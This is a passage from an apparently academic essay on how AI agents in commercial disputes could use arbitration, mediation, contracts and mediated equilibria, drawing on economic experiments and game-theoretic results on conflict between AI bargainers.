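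The derivation also assumes that adjudicators pick the offer closer to the award they consider appropriate. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested this by giving practising arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases, and the decisions strongly supported it. The award that the arbitrators seemed to consider appropriate was also much the same under both rules. This is good evidence about professional arbitrators, but a language model might choose the better-argued offer instead.

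In Farber's model, the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer and therefore wins more often. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, found signs of this in New Jersey, where police pay disputes went to final-offer arbitration unless both sides agreed to conventional arbitration. The unions won a high proportion of the final-offer cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the arbitrators were impartial and that the unions had made cautious offers. Average pay rises were lower under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that an adjudicator favours one side. An AI agent instructed to avoid bad outcomes might win most of its cases and still earn less than a bolder agent.

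### What a predictable adjudicator changes

A more predictable adjudicator brings the final offers closer together. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 10 to 2, the offers would move to about 57.5 and 62.5. The loser would then be 2.5 units worse off than it had expected on average, compared with 12.5 before. Final-offer arbitration therefore looks well suited to an AI adjudicator if the model is consistent, which would have to be tested.

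The standard deviation here measures the parties' uncertainty, not the model's randomness. A model that always gives the same answer to the same file can still surprise an agent that doesn't know what the other side will submit. Letting both agents examine past awards or run the model on sample cases can help reduce this uncertainty.

The choice of rule also matters less as an adjudicator becomes more predictable. Ashenfelter and Bloom describe an early result by the economist Vincent Crawford, who assumed that both parties know the adjudicator's ideal exactly. Neither party will then accept anything worse than that ideal, because each can get it by holding out. The outcome is therefore the same under both rules, whether the parties agree on the adjudicator's figure or the adjudicator imposes it.

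As Ashenfelter and Bloom point out, parties who agree in this way are just accepting an outcome that is already certain and saving themselves the fee. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the figure is right.

### Why cheap arbitration may attract more cases

Arbitration also influences the negotiations before it. Suppose both agents expect an average award of 60 and care only about averages. The seller's agent will accept as little as 60 minus its cost of arbitrating, and the buyer's agent will pay up to 60 plus its own cost. The width of the settlement range therefore equals their combined costs.

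The earlier range of 45 to 75 came from court costs of 15 for each side. With an AI adjudicator that costs each side 1, the range shrinks to 59 to 61.

Rational agents with the same expectations could still settle within that range, but a small disagreement about the likely award is enough to eliminate it. Suppose the seller's agent expects 65 and the buyer's agent expects 55. If the alternative is court, the seller's agent would accept 50 and the buyer's agent would pay 70, so they can settle anywhere between those amounts. If the alternative is AI arbitration, the seller's agent wants at least 64 and the buyer's agent will pay at most 56, so the case goes to the adjudicator.

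Predictability can narrow the settlement range further. An agent that dislikes risk will give up something to avoid an uncertain award, which widens the range. If each agent would give up 2 units to avoid an award with a standard deviation of 10, the range is 4 units wider. This amount is approximately proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so at a standard deviation of 2 each agent would give up only 0.08 units. Farber describes a trade-off in which uncertainty widens the settlement range but also moves the final offers further apart. A company that settles thousands of small disputes may not care about the risk in any one of them, in which case only the costs and the expectations matter.

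But predictability should also bring the agents' expectations closer together. In Crawford's extreme case, their expectations coincide, and parties who pay for arbitration settle every dispute to save the fee. Whether an AI adjudicator attracts more cases therefore depends on which falls faster, the cost of getting an award or the disagreement about what it will be. A tool that both agents can run on a shared file should reduce disagreement. If each agent runs it on its own account of the dispute, as the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator allows, both could become too optimistic.

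More cases would not necessarily be bad. If one dispute in ten reached court at a combined cost of 30, the average cost per dispute would be 3. If every dispute went to an AI adjudicator at a combined cost of 2, the average would be 2. The main danger is that low costs encourage claims that nobody would otherwise make. Suppose inventing faults would save the retailer 40 if the claim succeeded. At a cost of 15, its agent needs a 37.5% chance of success to make the claim worthwhile, but at a cost of 1 it needs only 2.5%.

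### Dispute rates in the laboratory

In theory, final-offer arbitration should encourage risk-averse parties to settle because it makes the award less predictable. With equilibrium offers of 47.5 and 72.5, each equally likely to win, the award has a standard deviation of 12.5, compared with 10 if the adjudicator imposed its ideal award. Laboratory experiments have mostly found that final-offer arbitration discourages settlement.

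In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990, published in *Econometrica* in 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues ran the first experiment to mechanise the arbitrator. People bargained over a sum of money, and an arbitration rule settled the outcome if they failed to agree. Instead of using a person as arbitrator, the experimenters drew the arbitrator's ideal awards from a fixed distribution, so that they could compare the rules under the same uncertainty. In a version without arbitration, the parties lost all the money if they didn't agree.

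Disputes were much rarer when failing to agree meant losing everything. They were also rarer under conventional arbitration when the award was less predictable, which suggests that some people were avoiding risk. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. In the comparison that used the same distribution for both, Dorobiala and colleagues report that the dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration.

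Dickinson identifies a weakness in this comparison. Under conventional arbitration, participants saw a table of 100 past draws from the arbitrator's distribution. Under final-offer arbitration, they saw pairs of past offers and the arbitrator's choices, which may have made the arbitrator look more predictable. If so, the settlement range would have seemed narrower, and the extra disputes might have come from how the experimenters presented the information.

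In his own experiment, Dickinson showed everyone the same kind of table. He had 48 pairs of students bargain over $2 in each of 20 rounds, five under each of four procedures. Disputes were again rarest without arbitration and more common under final-offer than conventional arbitration. But the difference between the two rules was statistically significant in only one of his three tests, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that they differ.

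Dickinson also tested combined arbitration, which Brams and Merrill devised to make the offers converge. If the adjudicator's ideal award lies between the two offers, the adjudicator picks the closer offer. Otherwise it imposes its ideal. A moderate offer is therefore less risky than under the ordinary final-offer rule. For example, if the seller's agent asks for 62 and the ideal turns out to be 75, the seller gets 75. In theory both offers converge on the median. But in Dickinson's experiment combined arbitration had the highest dispute rate, and the offers did not differ significantly from those under the final-offer rule.

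The final offers in these experiments were about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, which matches the formula for final-offer arbitration almost exactly. But if people made similar offers under a rule that should have produced no gap, they may not have been playing the equilibrium. Dickinson suggests that they may have instead used a rule of thumb, such as demanding a fixed share of the money.

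He attributes the disputes to optimism. In his other experiments, the party that wanted a low award expected the arbitrator's ideal award to average 466, while the one that wanted a high award expected 524. An optimistic party overestimates how often the arbitrator will choose its offer, which can make final-offer arbitration look better than conventional arbitration to both sides.

### When to exchange the offers

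The most recent of these experiments suggests that timing matters. Dorobiala and colleagues studied 1,530 negotiations among 204 students. One player had to pay the other, and only the recipient knew whether the case was strong or weak. The payer made a single offer. If the recipient rejected it, the dispute went to arbitration, which cost each side 75 cents, so the range of acceptable settlements was 150 cents wide.

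The experiment compared conventional arbitration, which had a dispute rate of 41.3%, with two versions of the final-offer rule. When the parties negotiated first and sent final offers to the arbitrator only if the talks failed, the dispute rate was 55.6%. When they exchanged final offers first and could still settle afterwards, it was 36.9%, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate under conventional arbitration.

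The high rate with early talks seems to come partly from a calculation that payers found difficult. Under conventional arbitration, a recipient with a weak case could expect 175 cents from the arbitrator, or 100 after costs, so an offer of 100 should have been enough. With talks before final offers, a payer whose offer was rejected would assume that the recipient had a strong case and make a generous final offer of 250. A recipient with a weak case could exploit this mistake by going to arbitration, where it would make 180 on average after costs. The payer therefore had to offer at least 180 to settle. Many payers didn't realise this, and 35% of their offers fell below the acceptable range, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration. Capable AI agents might make fewer such errors, so this result may not carry over to them.

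The table shows how much the dispute rate under each version differed from the rate under conventional arbitration. It includes two further studies that Dorobiala and colleagues describe, by Deck and colleagues (2007) and by Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening (2024). The 2024 study used the same set-up, except that the informed player made the settlement demand.

| Experiment | Talks before final offers | Talks after final offers |
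|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | +10 points | Not tested |
| Dickinson (2004 and 2005 experiments) | +5 to +7 | Not tested |
| Deck and colleagues | +12 | Not tested |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | +14 | −4 |
| Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening | +10 | +6 |

The case against early talks is fairly consistent, while the evidence on later talks is mixed. A system that uses final-offer arbitration should therefore probably reveal both offers and give the parties time to settle before the adjudicator chooses. The American Arbitration Association's default rules do this by having the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing. Software agents would presumably need much less time.

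### Disputes over several issues

Suppose the two agents disagree about the price of the cleaned database and the compensation for late delivery. Under issue-by-issue final-offer arbitration, the adjudicator can take the price from one side's offer and the compensation from the other's. Under the whole-package rule, it must accept one side's entire offer. New Jersey's police law used the whole-package rule for economic issues.

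Stevens warned that the whole-package rule could leave the adjudicator with two extreme and unworkable proposals. Critics have also argued that it tempts parties to slip an outrageous demand into an otherwise reasonable package. Powers (2018), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, reaches the opposite conclusion for two issues that both parties value the same way.

In Powers's model, the adjudicator has an ideal for each issue and chooses the package closer to that pair of ideals, measured as a straight line on a graph with one issue on each axis. Suppose each ideal has a standard deviation of 10 and the two have a correlation of 0.5, meaning that an adjudicator who favours the seller on one issue tends to favour the seller on the other. If the adjudicator decides each issue separately, each offer lies 12.5 from the mean. Under the whole-package rule, his formula puts each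 offer only 10.9 from the mean. Both sides moderate their offers on both issues because an extreme demand on one could lose them the whole package.

Powers also argues that whole-package awards vary more than issue-by-issue awards, which should encourage risk-averse parties to settle. In this example the difference is small. The standard deviation of the total award is about 21.7 under the whole-package rule and 20.5 under the issue-by-issue rule.

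These results depend on the parties agreeing about what each issue is worth, which they often won't. Suppose the data firm's agent offers to redo the last 2,000 records within two days for a total price of 70, while the retailer's agent proposes two weeks and a price of 50. An issue-by-issue adjudicator could order the work within two days at a price of 50, which neither side proposed and the data firm may be unable to deliver. The whole-package rule prevents this, and it lets each agent concede on the issue that matters less to it.

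It also requires the adjudicator to compare unlike things, such as money and days, and Powers assumes that both parties know how it will compare them. The designer of an AI system could meet that condition by publishing the formula, for example a fixed price for each day of delay. Otherwise, the agents would have to guess how the model weighs the issues, and that uncertainty could push their offers apart again.

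## When would self-interested agents accept arbitration and tell it the truth?

A decision rule matters only if both agents agree to arbitrate, and the award can reflect the facts only if the agents have a reason to report them honestly. Each agent will agree only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without arbitration. This is easy to arrange when both sides know how a fight would probably end, but harder when one side privately knows how strong its case is, because an agent with a weak case can claim to have a strong one.

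### What each side must expect

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute 100 units. If they can't agree, they fight, perhaps in court, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs each side 10 units, and both know that A would win with probability 0.7. A's outside option, its expected payoff from fighting, is therefore 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and B's is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

An adjudicator that always splits the money evenly would give A only 50, so A refuses. Any award to A between 60 and 80 is acceptable to both sides. (As before, the width of this range equals the combined cost of fighting.)

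The range depends on who would win a fight, not on who deserves to win. If A's advantage comes from a larger legal budget, the adjudicator must still give A at least 60, or A will refuse arbitration. Voluntary arbitration can save the parties the cost of a fight, but it can't do much for a party that would have lost.

### When only one side knows its strength

Now suppose that A may be strong or weak, and only A knows which. B knows the probabilities in the table.

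| | Probability | A's chance of winning | A's outside option | B's outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is strong** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 80 | 0 |
| **A is weak** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| **Average** | | 0.62 | 52 | 28 |

If B could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer 40. A weak A would accept and a strong A would fight, so B would get 42 on average. If B instead offered the 80 that a strong A requires, it would get 20. So without an adjudicator, 30% of these disputes would end in a fight.

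An adjudicator that always awarded 80 to A would satisfy A whether it was strong or weak. But B would get only 20, less than the 28 it expects from fighting, so B would refuse. Always awarding 60 to A would also fail, because a strong A would fight.

The adjudicator could ask A how strong it is, and award it 80 if it claims to be strong and 60 if it admits to being weak. But a weak A would gain 20 by lying, so every A would claim to be strong, every award would be 80, and B would refuse again.

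To make honesty worthwhile, the adjudicator has to make a claim of strength risky. Suppose it awards 80 to a self-declared strong agent with probability *p*, and otherwise declines to decide, so that the parties fight. A weak A that lies then expects:

80 × *p* + 40 × (1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*

A weak A gets 60 by being honest, so it tells the truth only if *p* is ½ or less. At least half of all strong claims must therefore end in a fight. Since 30% of agents are strong, the overall conflict rate is 15% when *p* is ½, half the rate under B's take-it-or-leave-it offer. A strong A loses nothing by accepting arbitration, because it expects 80 from either the award or a fight. B also accepts, because it expects 31 from arbitration and only 28 from making its own offer.

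When A truthfully claims to be strong, an award of 80 would leave A no worse off than a fight and B 20 better off, yet the adjudicator must refuse to make it half the time. If it always made the award, weak agents would learn that lying was safe. A program with fixed, published rules may be better at refusing than a human arbitrator who wants to settle the case. But the parties could settle privately after the adjudicator withdraws. B now believes that A is strong and would concede up to 100 to avoid a fight, so a weak A that expects such an offer will lie. The threat of refusal deters lying only if the parties give up the right to settle afterwards, which would be hard to enforce.

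### How much conflict is unavoidable?

The 15% figure applies only to awards of 80 and 60. If B binds itself before it hears the award, the adjudicator can give a weak A about 65.5. B then gets about 34.5 in those cases, less than the 40 it would expect from fighting a weak A, but it still averages 28 overall. Because a weak A now gets more by being honest, fewer fights are enough to deter lying. About 36% of strong claims end in conflict, or 10.9% of all disputes.

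A more complicated procedure, with more hearings or rounds of offers, could not do better. This follows from the revelation principle, which *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) uses to analyse both arbitration and mediation. Suppose that under some complicated procedure, weak agents do best by exaggerating in a particular way. A designer could build that exaggeration into the adjudicator's rules and ask agents for the truth instead. The agents would get the same results, and none would gain by lying, because lying would have the same effect as departing from their best strategy in the old procedure. The designer therefore needs to consider only procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium. In this example, the best of them has a conflict rate of 10.9%, as long as the adjudicator knows only what A tells it and nobody adds money.

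The principle doesn't show that agents will be honest in practice. The same rules may also have equilibria in which agents lie, and the argument assumes the adjudicator can commit to its rules.

Private information causes a similar loss in trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them. They showed that, in general, no procedure can be voluntary, make honesty worthwhile and complete every beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. Suppose the object is worth 30 to the seller and 70 to the buyer. The buyer has no reason to understate the object's value if it pays the lowest price at which the trade would still go ahead, which is 30. The seller has no reason to overstate the value if it receives the highest such price, which is 70. Someone else must then cover the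 gap of 40.

Their result assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade is possible in some cases, including when the parties' preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. For companies whose agents settle small claims, the original assumption is probably close enough.

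A subsidy would also end the fighting between A and B. The adjudicator would always award A 80, and an outsider would pay B 8 to bring B's total to 28. Few sponsors would find this worthwhile, because they would pay 8 in every dispute to prevent fights that waste only about 2.2 per dispute on average (20 units in 10.9% of disputes).

### Checking strength in confidence

An adjudicator that can verify A's strength doesn't need the threat of a fight. It awards A 80 if A is strong and 60 if A is weak. B expects 34, A gets at least its outside option in both cases, and the conflict rate falls from 15% to zero.

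Confidentiality matters because evidence of strength can lose value once the other side has seen it. Suppose A's case rests on a server log that B doesn't know about. If B could study the log and prepare a reply, A's chance of winning might fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and its outside option from 80 to 70. A might then prefer to keep the log secret and fight. If only the adjudicator sees the log, A can prove its strength without weakening its position. An AI adjudicator could be well suited to this because it can read the log in a sealed environment, release only the award and keep no copy. B would still have to trust that the log was genuine and that the adjudicator had read it.

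The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent that claims to be strong and fails the check receives 40. A weak A that lies receives 80 if it passes and 40 if it fails, so it gains nothing by lying if the adjudicator catches at least half of false claims. Failing honest agents is a bigger problem. If the adjudicator wrongly fails one strong agent in ten, a strong A expects only 76 and won't enter arbitration. The adjudicator would have to raise the award for a verified strong case to about 84.4, and it would then need to catch at least 55% of false claims.

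### When the power to enforce adds nothing

Hörner and colleagues prove that, in their model, a mediator who can only propose terms is as effective at preventing fights as an arbitrator whose awards bind the parties.

In the model, each side is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which. With the numbers from a later experiment, each side has an even chance of being strong, the two sides dispute 100 units, and a fight shrinks the total to 70. A strong side gets all 70 against a weak one, while evenly matched sides get 35 each.

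By the paper's formulas, the best arbitrator splits the money evenly between two weak parties and gives a strong party 62.5 against a weak one. If both claim to be strong, it splits the money evenly half the time and otherwise lets them fight. Seven disputes in eight end peacefully. But the award of 62.5 needs enforcement, because the strong party can infer from it that its opponent is weak, and would then rather fight for 70.

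A mediator can avoid the problem by hiding the opponent's weakness. When a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator proposes 70–30 with probability ⅝ and 50–50 with probability ⅜. It also proposes 50–50 to two strong parties half the time, so a strong party offered 50 can't tell whom it faces. The chance that its opponent is weak is 3/7, so fighting would give it an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, and it has no reason to reject the offer. Against a weak opponent, a strong party averages 62.5, the same as under arbitration, and the rate of peace is also the same.

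The same method works in the dispute between A and B. If the mediator also proposes 80 for A about 27% of the time when A is weak, B hears that proposal and thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. B then expects 20 from fighting, so it accepts the 20 it is offered. The conflict rate is again 10.9%.

The result depends on the mediator hearing each side privately, keeping the reports secret and committing to withdraw in some cases. Hörner and colleagues find that without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks, and there is no arbitration scheme the parties would agree to enter. The result also depends on what each side knows privately. They note that Fey and Ramsay found a mediator had no advantage over direct talks when each side privately knew only its own cost of fighting.

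### What people did in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this theory on 144 people, most of them students. Participants sent messages about their strength either to each other or privately to a computer that followed the optimal mediation program. The researchers displayed the program's rules on a screen throughout. On average, half the players were strong in one version of the experiment and a third in another.

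| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Theory's best case for the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half strong: weak players who admitted weakness** | 31% | 57% | 100% |
| **Half strong: disputes settled peacefully** | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **One-third strong: weak players who admitted weakness** | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| **One-third strong: disputes settled peacefully** | 49% | 46% | 78% |

Confidential messages made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but did not produce more peace. In the version where half the players were strong, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received. This was reasonable because in theory they are exactly indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting, so if they suspect even a little lying, fighting becomes the better choice.

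The version with fewer strong players, which didn't use concealment, also fell well short, mainly because the computer refused to mediate 228 times. It would have refused 107 times if every weak player had been honest. Players lost little by lying, since two-thirds of them, when weak, gave up no more than 5% of the payoff available to them.

The experiment did not test binding awards, which would not have stopped the lying but would have stopped the strong players from rejecting 50–50 proposals. Enforcement may therefore be more valuable among real agents than it is in the theory.

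Designers can make a system more robust by leaving a margin for error. For the experiment in which half the players were strong, Casella and colleagues calculate that the best program without concealment would in theory achieve peace 80% of the time instead of 87.5%, but a little lying would not make honest players reject its proposals. In the dispute between A and B, letting 60% of strong claims end in a fight instead of 50% would reduce a lying weak agent's payoff to 56, compared with 60 for honesty. It would also raise the conflict rate from 15% to 18%. AI agents may calculate more accurately than students, but an agent that expects some of its opponents to lie still has the same reason to reject a proposal with no margin for error.

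### What a refusal reveals

The calculations so far treat each agent's outside option as fixed. But if strong and weak agents respond differently to an offer of arbitration, a refusal reveals something about the agent's strength, and the other side may then fight or bargain differently.

Some agreements are possible only if some parties are expected to refuse them, so a refusal doesn't always mean that the designer made a mistake. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, show this with two firms considering a cartel. Firm 1 doesn't know whether its rival has low or high costs, and if either firm rejects the cartel, they compete. Celik and Peters construct an agreement that the rival accepts if its costs are low and rejects if they are high, so its answer reveals its costs before any competition begins. This lowers firm 1's expected profit from competing only slightly,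 from about 0.01475 to 0.01472, but that is enough for firm 1 to accept a deal it would otherwise have turned down.

The effect could be much larger in the dispute between A and B. Suppose B takes a refusal to arbitrate as proof that A is strong. B would then expect nothing from a fight and might offer 80 to settle. A weak A would do better to refuse and collect 80 than to enter arbitration and admit to a case worth 60. This can't last if every weak agent does it, because refusal would no longer indicate strength. Still, a designer can't assume that a weak A will settle for anything above 40. If the adjudicator can verify strength, strong agents have good reason to enter, so B will instead suspect that an agent that refuses is weak.

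An arbitration clause signed before A learns its strength avoids both problems. At that point A expects 52 from a future fight and B expects 28, so both would accept any fixed award to A between 52 and 72. The adjudicator could award 62, which is A's average chance of winning multiplied by the 100 units. It would not need to ask A anything, and no dispute would have to end in a fight. The drawback is that the award doesn't depend on the strength of A's case. An A that turns out to be strong would rather fight for an expected 80, so the clause works only if A can't escape it later.

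### Commitments made before arbitration

All these arguments assume that an agent will accept any award better than its outside option, and most also assume that each side correctly predicts the other's strategy. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, question both assumptions.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes agents that can bind themselves before bargaining begins, for example by committing never to accept less than half. Each agent eventually chooses a program that sets its demands and may adjust them based on information about the other agent's program. If the demands are incompatible, both agents take their outside options.

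In the first example, A is known to win with probability 0.7. If A has bound itself to accept no less than 70 and B no less than 35, no award can satisfy both. They therefore fight, and A expects 60 and B expects 20, even though an award of 70 to A would have left each of them 10 better off.

DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why even capable agents might not avoid this by checking each other's commitments first. A can write its program to demand more from any agent that looks before committing, because an agent that looks is probably willing to adapt. Suppose B expects to get 25 if it looks. If it commits blindly to demanding 35, it gets 35 if A gives way and 20 if A doesn't. B therefore expects to do better by committing blindly if it thinks A is more than one-third likely to give way. A can reason the same way, so the two may make incompatible demands even though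 each is acting sensibly on its beliefs.

DiGiovanni argues that bargaining agents often won't predict each other accurately enough to reach a Nash equilibrium. An agent's past behaviour is a poor guide if the stakes were lower then or if it has since changed its beliefs about its opponents. Reasonable agents can also draw different conclusions from the same record.

Before arbitration can settle a dispute, the parties must agree on an adjudicator. Suppose one available adjudicator would award A 62 and another would award it 78. Both agents would prefer either award to fighting, but B will insist on the first adjudicator and A on the second. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the general point that parties can also disagree about which rule to use for settling disputes, since each rule favours somebody. Agents that different companies trained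 separately may also have learned different ideas of what is fair.

This may not matter much today. DiGiovanni's model assumes fully credible commitments, no private information and only two agents. A company can usually override its purchasing agent, so the agent's threat to walk away is not very credible, and an agent that deals with many others has a reputation to protect. DiGiovanni doesn't expect adding private information or weaker commitments to change which remedies look most promising, but either could well change how often agents fail to agree.

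The little available evidence on current systems is mixed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. It reports that the statistical agents earned the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models bargained more conservatively. So today's language models may not be the agents most likely to commit to extreme demands, but a company that wanted to maximise its earnings might have reason to build one that did.

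One possible remedy is to make the fallback less destructive. In a safe Pareto improvement, agents agree in advance to change how they deal with each other so that, whatever happens, neither is worse off than without the change. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two parties that replace a war with a lottery at the same odds. If A and B did this, A would receive all 100 units with probability 0.7. The winner would get 100 instead of 90, and the loser 0 instead of −10. According to *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, such improvements do not change either side's demands, so neither has to give up bargaining power to join.

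An adjudicator could run the lottery, or it could award A 70 outright, which would suit agents that dislike risk. Both versions require the two sides to agree on the odds. If A might be strong or weak, a lottery at the average odds of 0.62 gives a strong A only 62, and it would rather fight for 80. A less wasteful fallback may also encourage higher demands. With the lottery in place, B expects 30 if its demand of 35 fails, compared with 25 if it looks first, so it should always commit blindly. Many more disputes might then end in the lottery, though each would waste much less than a fight.

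Penalties could also be graded. In a reply to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader suggests that two agents that have each committed to 51% could each reduce the other's share in proportion to the excess and to its own shortfall, instead of destroying everything. Under this rule both would end up with 47%, so together they would lose 6% of the total.

The remaining option is to settle the procedure before the agents can make conflicting commitments. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers can do this more easily than their later, more capable systems, because they know less about which rule will favour them and so have less to argue about. It also suggests that many developers might adopt the same third-party bargaining module because it works well. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards neither outcome as guaranteed. For commercial agents, the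 equivalent would be a standard arbitration clause that both sides adopt from the start. The order matters because an agent that has already bound itself to accept no less than 70 can sign only a clause that guarantees it 70.

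## Can handing decisions to a third party in advance make cooperation an equilibrium?

A standard arbitration clause settles in advance who will decide a dispute. Agents can go further and let a third party choose their actions before any dispute arises. In the prisoner's dilemma between the data firm's agent and the retailer's agent, this makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium even if the two never deal again. Contracts that attach payments to actions can do the same. Neither approach rules out mutual defection, so we can't tell from theory alone which outcome agents will reach.

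### A mediator that acts for whoever delegates

The game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed a mediator that agents can authorize to act for them according to a plan fixed beforehand. They developed the idea further in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). Agents don't have to use the mediator and can choose their own actions instead.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the plan needs only two rules. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf. Delegating becomes a third option in the earlier table, again with the seller's payoff first.

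| | Buyer's agent cooperates | Buyer's agent defects | Buyer's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Seller's agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Compare the bottom two rows from the seller's side:

- If the buyer's agent cooperates on its own, defecting and delegating both give the seller 3, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator.
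- If the buyer's agent defects, both give 1.
- If the buyer's agent delegates, defecting gives 1 and delegating gives 2.

Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. It is always better than cooperating directly, which gives 2, 0 and 0 in the same three cases. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the buyer's agent. If both delegate, each gets 2, and an agent that switched to defecting on its own would get 1.

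However, mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium. If the buyer's agent defects, the seller's agent gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch. This equilibrium is fragile, because even a small chance that the other side will delegate makes delegating the better choice.

A mediator's fee can discourage agents from delegating. Suppose the mediator charges 0.2 for every delegation, and delegating gains an agent 1 if the other agent also delegates and nothing otherwise. Delegating is then worthwhile only if the other agent is more than 20% likely to delegate. A mediator that charges only when both agents delegate avoids this problem, because an agent that delegates alone pays nothing.

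A promise of money can remove the bad equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz. For any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, a third party that can promise payments to the players can make each player's part a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. It needs to promise payments only for outcomes that then never occur. Here, the mediator could promise 0.5 to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then give an agent 3.5, 1.5 or 2, depending on whether the other cooperates, defects or delegates, compared with 3, 1 or 1 from defecting. Both agents would delegate, so the mediator would never pay the 0.5, but it would still need enough money to make the promise credible.

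The mediator has to defect against an agent that cooperates directly, or delegating would not be at least as good as defecting in every case. A third party that could see what such an agent had done could treat it better, and *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) considers mediators that respond to the actions of agents that don't delegate. But if the mediator cooperated with a direct cooperator, a delegating agent would get 2 from that encounter, while a defecting agent would get 3.

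### More agents and other games

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general definition of a mediated equilibrium. Each agent may delegate to the mediator by sending it a message, and those that do form a coalition. The mediator has a plan that sets the actions of each possible coalition's members, possibly at random. If the plan makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. Symmetric games always have a mediated equilibrium that maximises the agents' total payoff.

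In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for any game where some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium. If all agents delegate, the mediator plays the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium strategies for the agents that delegated. If only one agent refuses, its opponents all play the equilibrium, so it can't get more than its equilibrium payoff, which is less than it would get by delegating.

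This construction gives every agent a veto. Suppose three agents each have 1 unit to keep or put into a common pool, and the pool grows by half before they share it equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5, and if none does, each keeps 1. If the mediator still contributed for two delegators when the third agent refused, the refuser would get 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining, so every agent would want to be the one that refuses. The veto removes this incentive, but it also lets a single faulty or stubborn agent stop the other two from cooperating.

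Delegating is also not always as safe as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. In Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, an investor decides whether to invest more money with a partner, which decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If only the investor delegates, a cautious mediator withholds the money, and the investor gets only 6 when its partner would have shared. It is still an equilibrium for both to delegate, but an investor that expects its partner to share without a mediator would do better to invest directly.

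### Contracts that change the payoffs

Agents can also keep control of their actions and agree on payments that depend on what each agent does. Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on harms that one business causes another, such as pollution. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that requires an agent that defects to pay the other 2 units.

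| | Buyer's agent cooperates | Buyer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Seller's agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Once both agents have signed, cooperating gives an agent 2 and defecting gives it 1, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Any payment above 1 has this effect. But the contract takes effect only if both sign, so both refusing to sign and then defecting is also an equilibrium, as it was with arbitration.

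It matters that both agents must sign. Suppose instead that each agent can promise on its own to pay 2 if it defects. If only the buyer's agent promises this, it will cooperate to avoid paying, and the seller's agent can defect and collect 3. Each agent therefore prefers that the other make the promise. Tewolde and colleagues cite a broader result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) that unilateral promises of payment don't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later researchers have studied contracts that all parties must accept and payments that agents promise in small steps.

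Contracts can also solve problems that a mediator can't. Suppose the seller's agent earns 1 by doing nothing and 0 by doing a task worth 10 to the buyer. It won't delegate to a mediator that would make it do the task, because it would lose 1. If the buyer's agent promises to pay 5 for the task, each side ends up with 5. The agents need a form of value they can transfer, which for commercial agents is usually money.

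### Commitments without a third party

Two agents may not need a mediator if each can make its own commitment depend on the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each fund gets 30,000 units of value if both clean streets and 40,000 if both fight global warming, but 50,000 if it cleans streets while the other fights global warming. Each would gain from a binding promise to fight global warming if the other does.

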